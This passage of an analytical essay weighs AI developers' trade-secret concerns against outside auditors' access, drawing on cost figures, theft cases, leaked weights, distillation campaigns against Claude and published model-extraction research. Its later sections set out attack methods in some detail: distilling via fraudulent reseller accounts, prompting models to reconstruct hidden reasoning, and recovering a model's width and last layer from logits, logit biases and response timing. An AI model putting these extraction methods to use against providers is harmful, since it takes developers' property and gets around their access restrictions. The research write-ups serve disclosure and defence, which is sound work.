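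Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers save money this way. A company that copies what works should spend less on experiments, so final training runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. They rightly call the evidence inconclusive, because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure for V3 covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Amodei claimed at the same 2025 event that DeepSeek, like Anthropic, had spent billions on the research and other work around its model. He was talking about a competitor and gave no financial records to support the figure, but the research certainly cost much more than the run. DeepSeek then published many of the results for free, so the cost of acquiring knowledge doesn't always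 determine how closely a company guards it.

### Data, people and chips

Licensed data is expensive, but several developers can buy the same archive. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years, and it has sold access to both Google and OpenAI. The archive gives neither company an advantage over the other, though it may give both an advantage over a company that can't afford it.

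Developers pay contractors for training material that nobody else has. Surge AI, which employs people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces and other practice environments for reinforcement learning. Even a list of the tasks in these environments would show a rival which skills the developer wanted its models to learn next.

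The reaction to a deal in June 2025 shows that developers consider an outsider's access dangerous when the outsider is tied to a competitor. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a contractor that had been producing training data for several of Meta's competitors. Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year, even though the work showed Scale what Google was training its models to do. Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google planned to end most of the work, and that Scale's customers feared Meta would learn their research priorities. This suggests that rules about whom else auditors work for would address much of the developers' concern.

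Pay is harder to interpret, because a researcher brings both skill and knowledge of a former employer's methods. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Deitke was known for his work at Ai2, which publishes its methods, so Meta can hardly have been paying for a rival's secrets. But that same summer it hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and knew unpublished methods. The high pay does show that few people have the skill to use a recipe. Someone who reads a developer's research notes during an audit doesn't gain that skill, nor does a competitor who hears about the notes from an auditor.

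Chips and data centres cost far more than data or staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By November it had committed $900.9 billion to future infrastructure. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

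Little of this spending is secret, partly because the companies that supply the computing have to report on their own business. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus, which lists a cloud agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centres.

How a developer uses its chips remains sensitive, including how much work it gets from each chip and how it divides them between research and serving customers. Anthropic's objection to publishing "compute or training information" is reasonable if the phrase refers to the size of an unannounced training run, but much less so if it refers to total spending, which Anthropic has since disclosed to investors.

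### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic was selling about 956 million shares at $83 each, to raise some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), so it had a strong reason to advertise its advantages. It also had a reason to mention every conceivable danger, since investors can sue over a misleading omission. Risks take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The inclusion of a danger is therefore weak evidence that it is large, but the descriptions do show how Anthropic expects to lose its secrets.

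Anthropic told investors that outsiders had tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, including by sending them systematic queries, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It expects many such attempts to come through its own products. If they succeed, its products could become less distinctive and competitors could launch similar ones at lower cost. Anthropic also described model weights as valuable targets for spies working for governments. These threats come from customers and intruders, who have not signed the kind of confidentiality agreement an auditor would.

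Anthropic also said in its prospectus that it had delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Leads in this business are short, so the delay was a real sacrifice, and it makes the concern about weights more credible than warnings alone would. It doesn't show how much of the concern is commercial, because Anthropic also fears what a thief could do with a dangerous model.

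In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it cannot do this. Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. If the plan works, its most valuable secrets will be an unreleased model and the methods for using it in research, which are also what evaluators of runaway development most want to see. Yet Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic is willing to have embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not follow. Anthropic apparently expects to protect its secrets from the evaluators, or considers the benefits worth the risk.

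Executives have put higher values on methods than on most other secrets. In March 2025, Amodei said of AI companies' algorithms that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the American government for help against industrial espionage, particularly by China, and was not discussing auditors. He had an interest in making the threat sound serious, and he didn't say which secrets he meant or how he had valued them.

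Still, the figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 at about $9 billion. At that level of spending, a method that cut the compute needed for the same research by 1.1 percent would save about $100 million in a year. Many improvements could save that much, and some of them could fit in a few lines of code.

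### How long a lead lasts

A secret's value depends on how long it stays useful, and the first reasoning models are an example with clear dates. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but didn't explain exactly how. It also hid the raw chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's debut, it released R1 with its weights and a description of the method.

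DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Distillation may explain part of the short delay. OpenAI also shortened it by selling o1, which revealed that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at reasoning. Denain and Wu note that followers sometimes only need to learn that something is possible, because they can then concentrate their efforts on it. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor cannot protect that kind of secret once the product is on sale.

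However, counting from the release date understates how long a secret lasted. Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, and later reported that the company had renamed it Strawberry, the code name by which o1 was known before its release. OpenAI therefore had at least the beginnings of the method some 14 months before R1 appeared. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in early 2024 could have seen it when it was most valuable. This is a good reason to treat access to unreleased work more carefully than access to models already on sale.

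Open-weight models have followed closed ones fairly closely. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind on average, based on combined benchmark scores. Open models small enough to run on a home computer take longer, but in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* Epoch AI expects even those to match a new frontier capability in less than a year. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, because developers can train open models for well-known tests and the models can still be less reliable in daily use.

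Developers with far less compute have also kept close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in a year. The article attributes much of the followers' success to using compute more efficiently. A leader's secret loses much of its value once a follower reaches a similar result without it.

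Some of a developer's commercial advantage doesn't depend on secrets, so an evaluator couldn't give it to a competitor. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors written before the filing, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months but argues that the costs of switching to another supplier last longer. Companies have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into their systems for testing and releasing software, and replacing it would take more than a better model.

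Google seems to have reached a similar view of how quickly research loses its value. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Such a short delay would make little sense if the company thought these methods remained valuable for years. But it may publish only the less important ones and keep the best secret indefinitely.

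Amodei's estimate of technical progress gives much the same figure. He said in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $50 million to match in six months and $25 million in a year, so the saving from stealing it would halve every six months. He added that companies' spending was rising about tenfold a year because better models were worth more. A method that cuts costs by a fixed percentage can therefore become more valuable as spending grows, until competitors find it.

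### An illustration: stolen weights and a stolen method

Suppose a secret's value to a rival is the monthly advantage it gives, multiplied by the number of months until the rival would have found or outgrown it anyway. The table applies this formula to two developers that receive a stolen method. The small developer spends $12 million a month on research compute, about as much as MiniMax did, and the large one spends $750 million a month, about as much as OpenAI did in 2025. The method reduces the cost of research compute by 10 percent. All the other figures are invented.

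| Stolen asset | Value to the small developer | Value to the large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $30 million × 6 months = $180 million | $10 million × 3 months = $30 million |
| Training method | $1.2 million × 12 months = $14 million | $75 million × 12 months = $900 million |

The small developer gains more from the weights because its own model is much worse, and the large one gains more from the method because its research budget is very large. If the large developer's budget tripled steadily over the year, the method would be worth about $1.6 billion instead of $900 million. If it discovered the method itself after four months, roughly the time between o1 and R1, the original $900 million would fall to $300 million.

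The figure for the weights is probably too high, because the advantage they give shrinks as other models improve. If that advantage fell steadily to zero over the six months, the total for the small developer would be $90 million. A thief would also have trouble selling a stolen model openly. The figure for the method could be too low if Anthropic's plan to close the loop succeeds. A company that used the method to build a better research model might make its next discoveries sooner, and its gain would outlast the twelve months.

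The calculation also shows that an audit's risk depends on its timing, because a leak benefits a rival only for the months left in the method's life. If an evaluator accidentally revealed the method nine months into its twelve-month life, the large developer would gain $225 million rather than $900 million. If the evaluator's report mentioned it after a year, the large developer would gain nothing.

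## What rivals, insiders and intruders have taken

Recorded thefts and leaks help check estimates of a secret's value, because they show what people wanted and how they got it out.

This record is incomplete, and some kinds of loss are more likely to be missing than others. A company can report a theft only if it notices it, and even then it may keep quiet. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives told staff and the board that April, but the public learned of it only from The New York Times in July 2024. Copying files leaves traces in computer logs, but an engineer can remember that a method failed and take that knowledge to a new job without leaving any, so training recipes have probably leaked more often than the known cases show. Many of the details also come from legal complaints, which set out one side's allegations before a court has tested them.

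### Google's data-centre files

The case against Linwei Ding is better documented than most because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began taking confidential files in May 2022. He copied their contents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

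Google logged file transfers, ran a system meant to catch data leaving its network and limited the access of employees travelling in China. It confronted Ding only in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files to a second account while in China. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found the earlier uploads at the end of the month, more than 19 months after the first one, when it learned that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing.

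All seven categories of secrets in the charges concerned infrastructure. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These secrets suited Ding's business plan, which model weights would have done little to help. His company, Zhisuan, intended to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, and one of its documents described a need to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

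The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, after three hours of deliberation. Prosecutors had identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets and argued that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers replied that he had never used, shared or tried to sell them.

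In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but left the seven counts of theft standing (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge wrote in his order that the evidence suggested Ding meant "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret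 theft*.

Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. If so, showing such a document to a dozen evaluators in an audit would increase the number of people with access by less than 0.01 percent. Far fewer people could probably open the most sensitive files, because the indictment describes further limits on access to the trade secrets themselves, and the jury evidently thought that Google had protected them well enough.

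Ding's method matters as much as the number of readers. He had a company laptop, an internet connection and a year of unsupervised access. An evaluator who reads documents on the developer's machine in a supervised room has none of these. An embedded evaluator with access like an employee's might have all three, and would need tighter controls than those Ding got around.

### xAI's engineers

The files in dispute between xAI and OpenAI were closer to the model. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It accused him of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. A judge barred him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The next month xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight engineers and executives had left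 xAI that summer, nearly all for OpenAI.

xAI amended its complaint that autumn and listed what it regarded as its secrets. In a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the list begins with Grok's source code and architecture, including how xAI trains and fine-tunes the model, splits text into tokens and makes its answers safer. It goes on to the design of the chip clusters that serve Grok, the cabling, power and cooling of data centres, and commercial matters such as product plans and suppliers' prices. Weights do not appear in the summary. Source code is a more natural thing for an engineer to take to a well-equipped competitor, because it shows how a rival trains its models, and OpenAI already had good weights of its own.

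That reading assumes OpenAI wanted the material, which xAI never showed. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were notably absent, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI said one former employee had copied files, including a recording of a meeting about the company's plans, and another had tried and failed to open a document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. Two admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. But xAI alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged any theft or that anyone there had used the secrets, and "mere possession" of a secret is not misappropriation.

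xAI tried again in March, pointing out that OpenAI had asked about past projects and considered where in the company Li would fit best. According to Bloomberg Law, Lin called such things a routine part of hiring when she dismissed the suit for the second time in June, and she did not allow another amendment.

The rulings leave open whether xAI lost anything. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, and the case ended too early for xAI to search OpenAI's records for its own code.

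Even with those records, it might have struggled, because a stolen file's influence on a finished model is hard to trace, as the lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. She describes a 2019 case about self-driving cars in which the court relied on indirect evidence. A former WeRide executive had founded a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed it so fast independently, and the court ordered an injunction. The same argument would be much weaker against an AI company. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and nobody has shown that it had OpenAI's code.

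Developers therefore have good reason to put more effort into preventing leaks than into suing over them. To sue an auditor for breach of contract, however, they wouldn't need to trace the recipe beyond the auditor.

The case also suggests that evaluators are less likely to spread know-how than departing employees are. Courts in some states will act against an employee who takes a similar new job, on the theory that the employee will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects this theory and refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. An engineer who spent three years developing a training recipe in San Francisco can therefore move straight to a rival across town. An evaluator who spent six weeks reading about the recipe knows much less, and the developer has more power to restrict where the evaluator's organisation works next, because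 California's courts treat such terms between businesses more leniently. Evaluators can still spread know-how, but developers already live with employees taking it to rivals, and benefit from this when they hire.

### Intruders and suppliers

In 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. According to The New York Times, he didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

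In October 2026 eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral said the agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. The companies disagreed about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral had broken the rules under which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws.

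In both cases the intruders got into communication systems, not those that hold the models. Companies guard weights more closely than chat, and terabytes of data are harder to move unnoticed. But chat can also reveal training methods. A dozen messages about why a training run failed could help a competitor more than any customer list, so an auditor's notes and email need protection even if the auditor never has access to the weights.

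Suppliers have been careless with the same sort of material. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, the training-data contractor that Google and others were then leaving, had kept thousands of pages about its clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. They included Google's own instruction manuals, marked confidential, which explained what was wrong with its chatbot and how contractors should help fix it. Like an auditor, Scale was an outside firm that served several competitors at once and held written descriptions of their unreleased work. Of the recorded cases, this one gives developers the best reason to ask how an evaluator stores its documents.

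Weights have leaked too, usually after a company shared copies. In February 2023 Meta began sending its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Intruders have also stolen weights directly from a developer. In October 2022 they broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and took its software and several models.

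None of these was the best model of a leading developer, and Meta gave away LLaMA's successor five months after the leak. Still, the LLaMA leak is close to what developers say they fear, since outside researchers had the files and a single copy was enough for them to spread. The leak is a reason to refuse to send auditors the weights, but not a reason to refuse them an interface for running tests on the developer's own machines, because they would have no copy to post.

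### How customers copy a model

Customers can use distillation to copy much of what a model can do without seeing its files. They send the stronger model, known as the teacher, a large set of prompts covering the skills they want, such as fixing software bugs, and save its answers. They discard bad answers where they can check them, for instance by running the code. They then train their own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers.

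During training, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a saved answer. The penalty at each point is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over millions of tokens, until the student tends to answer as the teacher would.

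Copiers can also use a teacher to grade the student's answers, rewarding the student for high marks, or to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, the result depends partly on how many outputs copiers obtain and how much computing power they have.

The penalty also explains why copiers want the raw chain of thought. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and training on it teaches the student model little about how to reach it. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and the checks that exposed them, and the student learns from each token. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 by training a much smaller model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the 2024 competition problems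 on which R1 had scored 79.8 percent. The same small model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described attempts to copy their models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google cited an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, Lawfare reports. Anthropic gives the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

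| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. No single prompt looked suspicious, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times and concentrated on a few valuable skills. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,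 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Customers can't see Claude's raw chain of thought, so some of the effort went into recreating it. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well. The resulting text may differ from Claude's raw chain of thought, but these attempts suggest that the companies valued reasoning highly and that hiding it had made it harder to get.

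The campaigns were cheap for what they yielded. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the three developers collected about 32 billion tokens. Anthropic's list price for output from its mid-range models was then $15 per million tokens, so this output would have cost about $480,000, plus the cost of the prompts. The accused companies spent hundreds of times as much on computing.

In September the American government made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the country's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic accused. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably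 with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They advise American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training.

### How much distillation explains

Few people in the field doubt that Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs, but the advisory doesn't settle how much of their progress this explains. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Most of the models on the list, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after that, so they could only have helped with updated versions. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after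 mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but these slips are a reason for caution about their stronger claims.

DeepSeek answered the charge about R1 when it published its method in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model was trained on web pages and so would have picked up AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain, but he thought other groups' attempts to repeat the work showed that reinforcement learning was enough to get very good results. Outsiders can test this kind of reply because DeepSeek published its method.

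Anthropic's own figures suggest that distillation helped some companies more than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total about 300 million tokens if they averaged 2,000 each, or 0.002 percent of the text on which it trained V3. Text used late in training has far more effect than its volume suggests, but 150,000 examples is still less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to distil R1 into a small model. Distillation can have contributed only modestly to DeepSeek's success unless it took much more from other companies or through accounts that Anthropic missed. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times as many as in the R1 experiment and concentrated on coding, so they could account for a good deal of its models' coding ability.

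The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues in the same announcement that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If that is true, their progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, doubted in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models would last, since American companies were getting better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A company that relies on distillation needs new outputs each time the model it copies improves.

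However much distillation has contributed to rivals' models, it lets a competitor acquire part of a model's value by paying for its answers, without an insider or a break-in. Developers accept this risk because they can't sell answers without it.

### What auditors might add

Most audits involve far fewer queries than a distillation campaign. In one experimental lie-detection audit, Goyal, Cen and Ho used between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three Anthropic reported, used at least 50 times as many.

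Tests of dangerous abilities can need many more exchanges. If a model attempts 200 tasks ten times each and takes 100 steps per attempt, the evaluation produces 200,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. If the developer also shows the evaluator the raw chain of thought, as four developers did for METR in early 2026, and each step contains 2,000 tokens of it, the evaluator ends up with 400 million tokens of text that customers can't buy. A student model trained on this text would learn a narrow range of skills because it covers only 200 tasks, but a competitor would still want it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts on its own machines and letting the evaluator read them there.

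At least one group of outside testers has deliberately leaked its access. In November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a working version online for anyone to use. They were protesting against unpaid work and OpenAI's control over which videos they could share. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours. The artists said the company had recruited them partly as red-teamers, people who look for a system's faults, though their work had little in common with a safety audit. The public generated some videos, but the leak did not expose the model's weights because the artists never had them.

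Ding and the former xAI employees were insiders, the distillers were customers, and Scale AI was a contractor. METR described its two security incidents in 2026 as near-misses. These cases don't show that auditors are safe, because few audits have involved white-box access or a close view of training, so auditors have rarely seen a recipe they could leak.

A longer record of audits without leaks would reduce the uncertainty about risk only slowly. If 20 deep audits took place without a leak, and any leak would have come to light, the true risk could still be as high as 14 percent per audit at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 audits without a leak.

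## What experiments have extracted from models through their public interfaces

Auditors add to a model's exposure only if they learn something outsiders couldn't. Anyone who buys access can send the model almost any text and measure its output. Since at least 2023, researchers have used such access to recover details of models' architecture and fragments of their training data, and to make rough estimates of their size.

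### How logits reveal a model's width

To pick the next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of d numbers, h, where d is the model's width. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has d columns and V rows, one row for each token in its vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, is the list of V logits. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

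Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns. Once someone has collected d sufficiently different lists, any further list is a weighted sum of those. So a table of logit lists has a rank of at most d, however many prompts produced it.

A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows how this gives the width away. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that three prompts produce the hidden lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). An outsider sees only the logits:

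| Token | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| E | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first. The third prompt added nothing new, and a fourth wouldn't either, so the width must be two.

Rounding errors hide such exact relations in real data, so researchers calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. For the toy table, they are 16.5, 3.6 and 0. For a real model, the values that should be zero are tiny instead, and the model's width is the number of values before the sudden drop.

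The table also contains a distorted copy of W. The table's first two columns are W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made up of the first two hidden lists, which the outsider doesn't know. Extra prompts can't remove the distortion, because different versions of W can produce identical logits. For example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden list would leave all the logits unchanged. For a real model, the unknown matrix is d × d.

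### The experiments on OpenAI's models

Commercial developers didn't offer complete lists of logits, but two groups independently reconstructed them in early 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this by combining two features of OpenAI's API, which reported the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit.

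The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token R that had been likeliest to begin with. The interface then reported a log-probability y for each of the five. For any boosted token i,

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same unknown amount from every token's logit, so that amount cancels out when two tokens are compared. The researchers worked through the vocabulary four tokens at a time and obtained every logit relative to R's, which was all they needed.

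They tried this on five models, with OpenAI's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

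OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the copied last layer matched the real one almost exactly once the researchers allowed for the unknown distortion. They didn't copy the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights, and deleted the data they had collected.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo without confirmation from OpenAI. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from the model and put the cost of finding its width at under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers would make a model look wider than it is.

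OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers returned log-probabilities only for the tokens the model produced and no longer accepted biases. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone who can still set biases can work out the logits by adjusting the biases until the model produces a different token, using about four queries per logit.

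The changes also deprived customers of a way to detect updates that a developer hadn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the columns of W act as a signature. If a model's logits change but remain mixtures of the same columns, the developer has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the columns themselves have changed, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. The researchers thought the benefit of detecting updates outweighed the harm to developers.

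### What the last layer is worth

In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the last layer would hold 100,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 820 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of the model. That layer alone would not be enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because the steps separating those layers are not simple multiplications.

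The width is more useful to know than the layer, but it doesn't determine the model's size. By the formula 12Ld², a model with a width of 4,096 has 6.4 billion weights if it has 32 layers and twice as many if it has 64. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models of that width do. They said the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

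Such a guess would help a competitor estimate OpenAI's costs but not improve its own model, as Finlayson and colleagues argued in defence of publishing. Carlini and colleagues likewise saw no immediate practical consequences of copying the last layer, although they thought it might help with later attacks. OpenAI and Google were right to want to close the leak, but it exposed far less than a theft of the weights would.

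### What narrower interfaces still give away

Ellis and colleagues tested whether the new restrictions had worked. Their method, NightVision, assumes that a customer sees only the log-probability of the token the model produces. To fill a table like the one above, the customer needs log-probabilities for the same tokens under many prompts, but can no longer choose which tokens to see.

The workaround was to use prompts that hardly resemble normal text, such as jumbles of Braille, emoji and several alphabets. These give the model little basis for predicting the next token, so its output varies widely. If the customer sends each prompt often enough, some tokens eventually appear in the responses to nearly all the prompts, and those tokens form a complete table.

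The researchers tested this on 32 open models, whose widths they could check. Their estimates were off by 23 percent on average. They came within 10 percent of the true width for 12 models and were exactly right for four. Some of the worst errors, of roughly half, were on ordinary designs such as Llama and Qwen, probably because even the largest number of samples had not produced enough shared tokens.

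They then used response times to estimate the number of layers. When the input is very long, most of the delay before the first token of the answer comes from attention, and the delay T follows roughly

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the input, and β and α are constants that the researchers estimated from open models. Suppose two models have the same width and run on the same equipment, and the delay grows 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ² for one as for the other. If the faster one has 32 layers, the slower one should have about 48.

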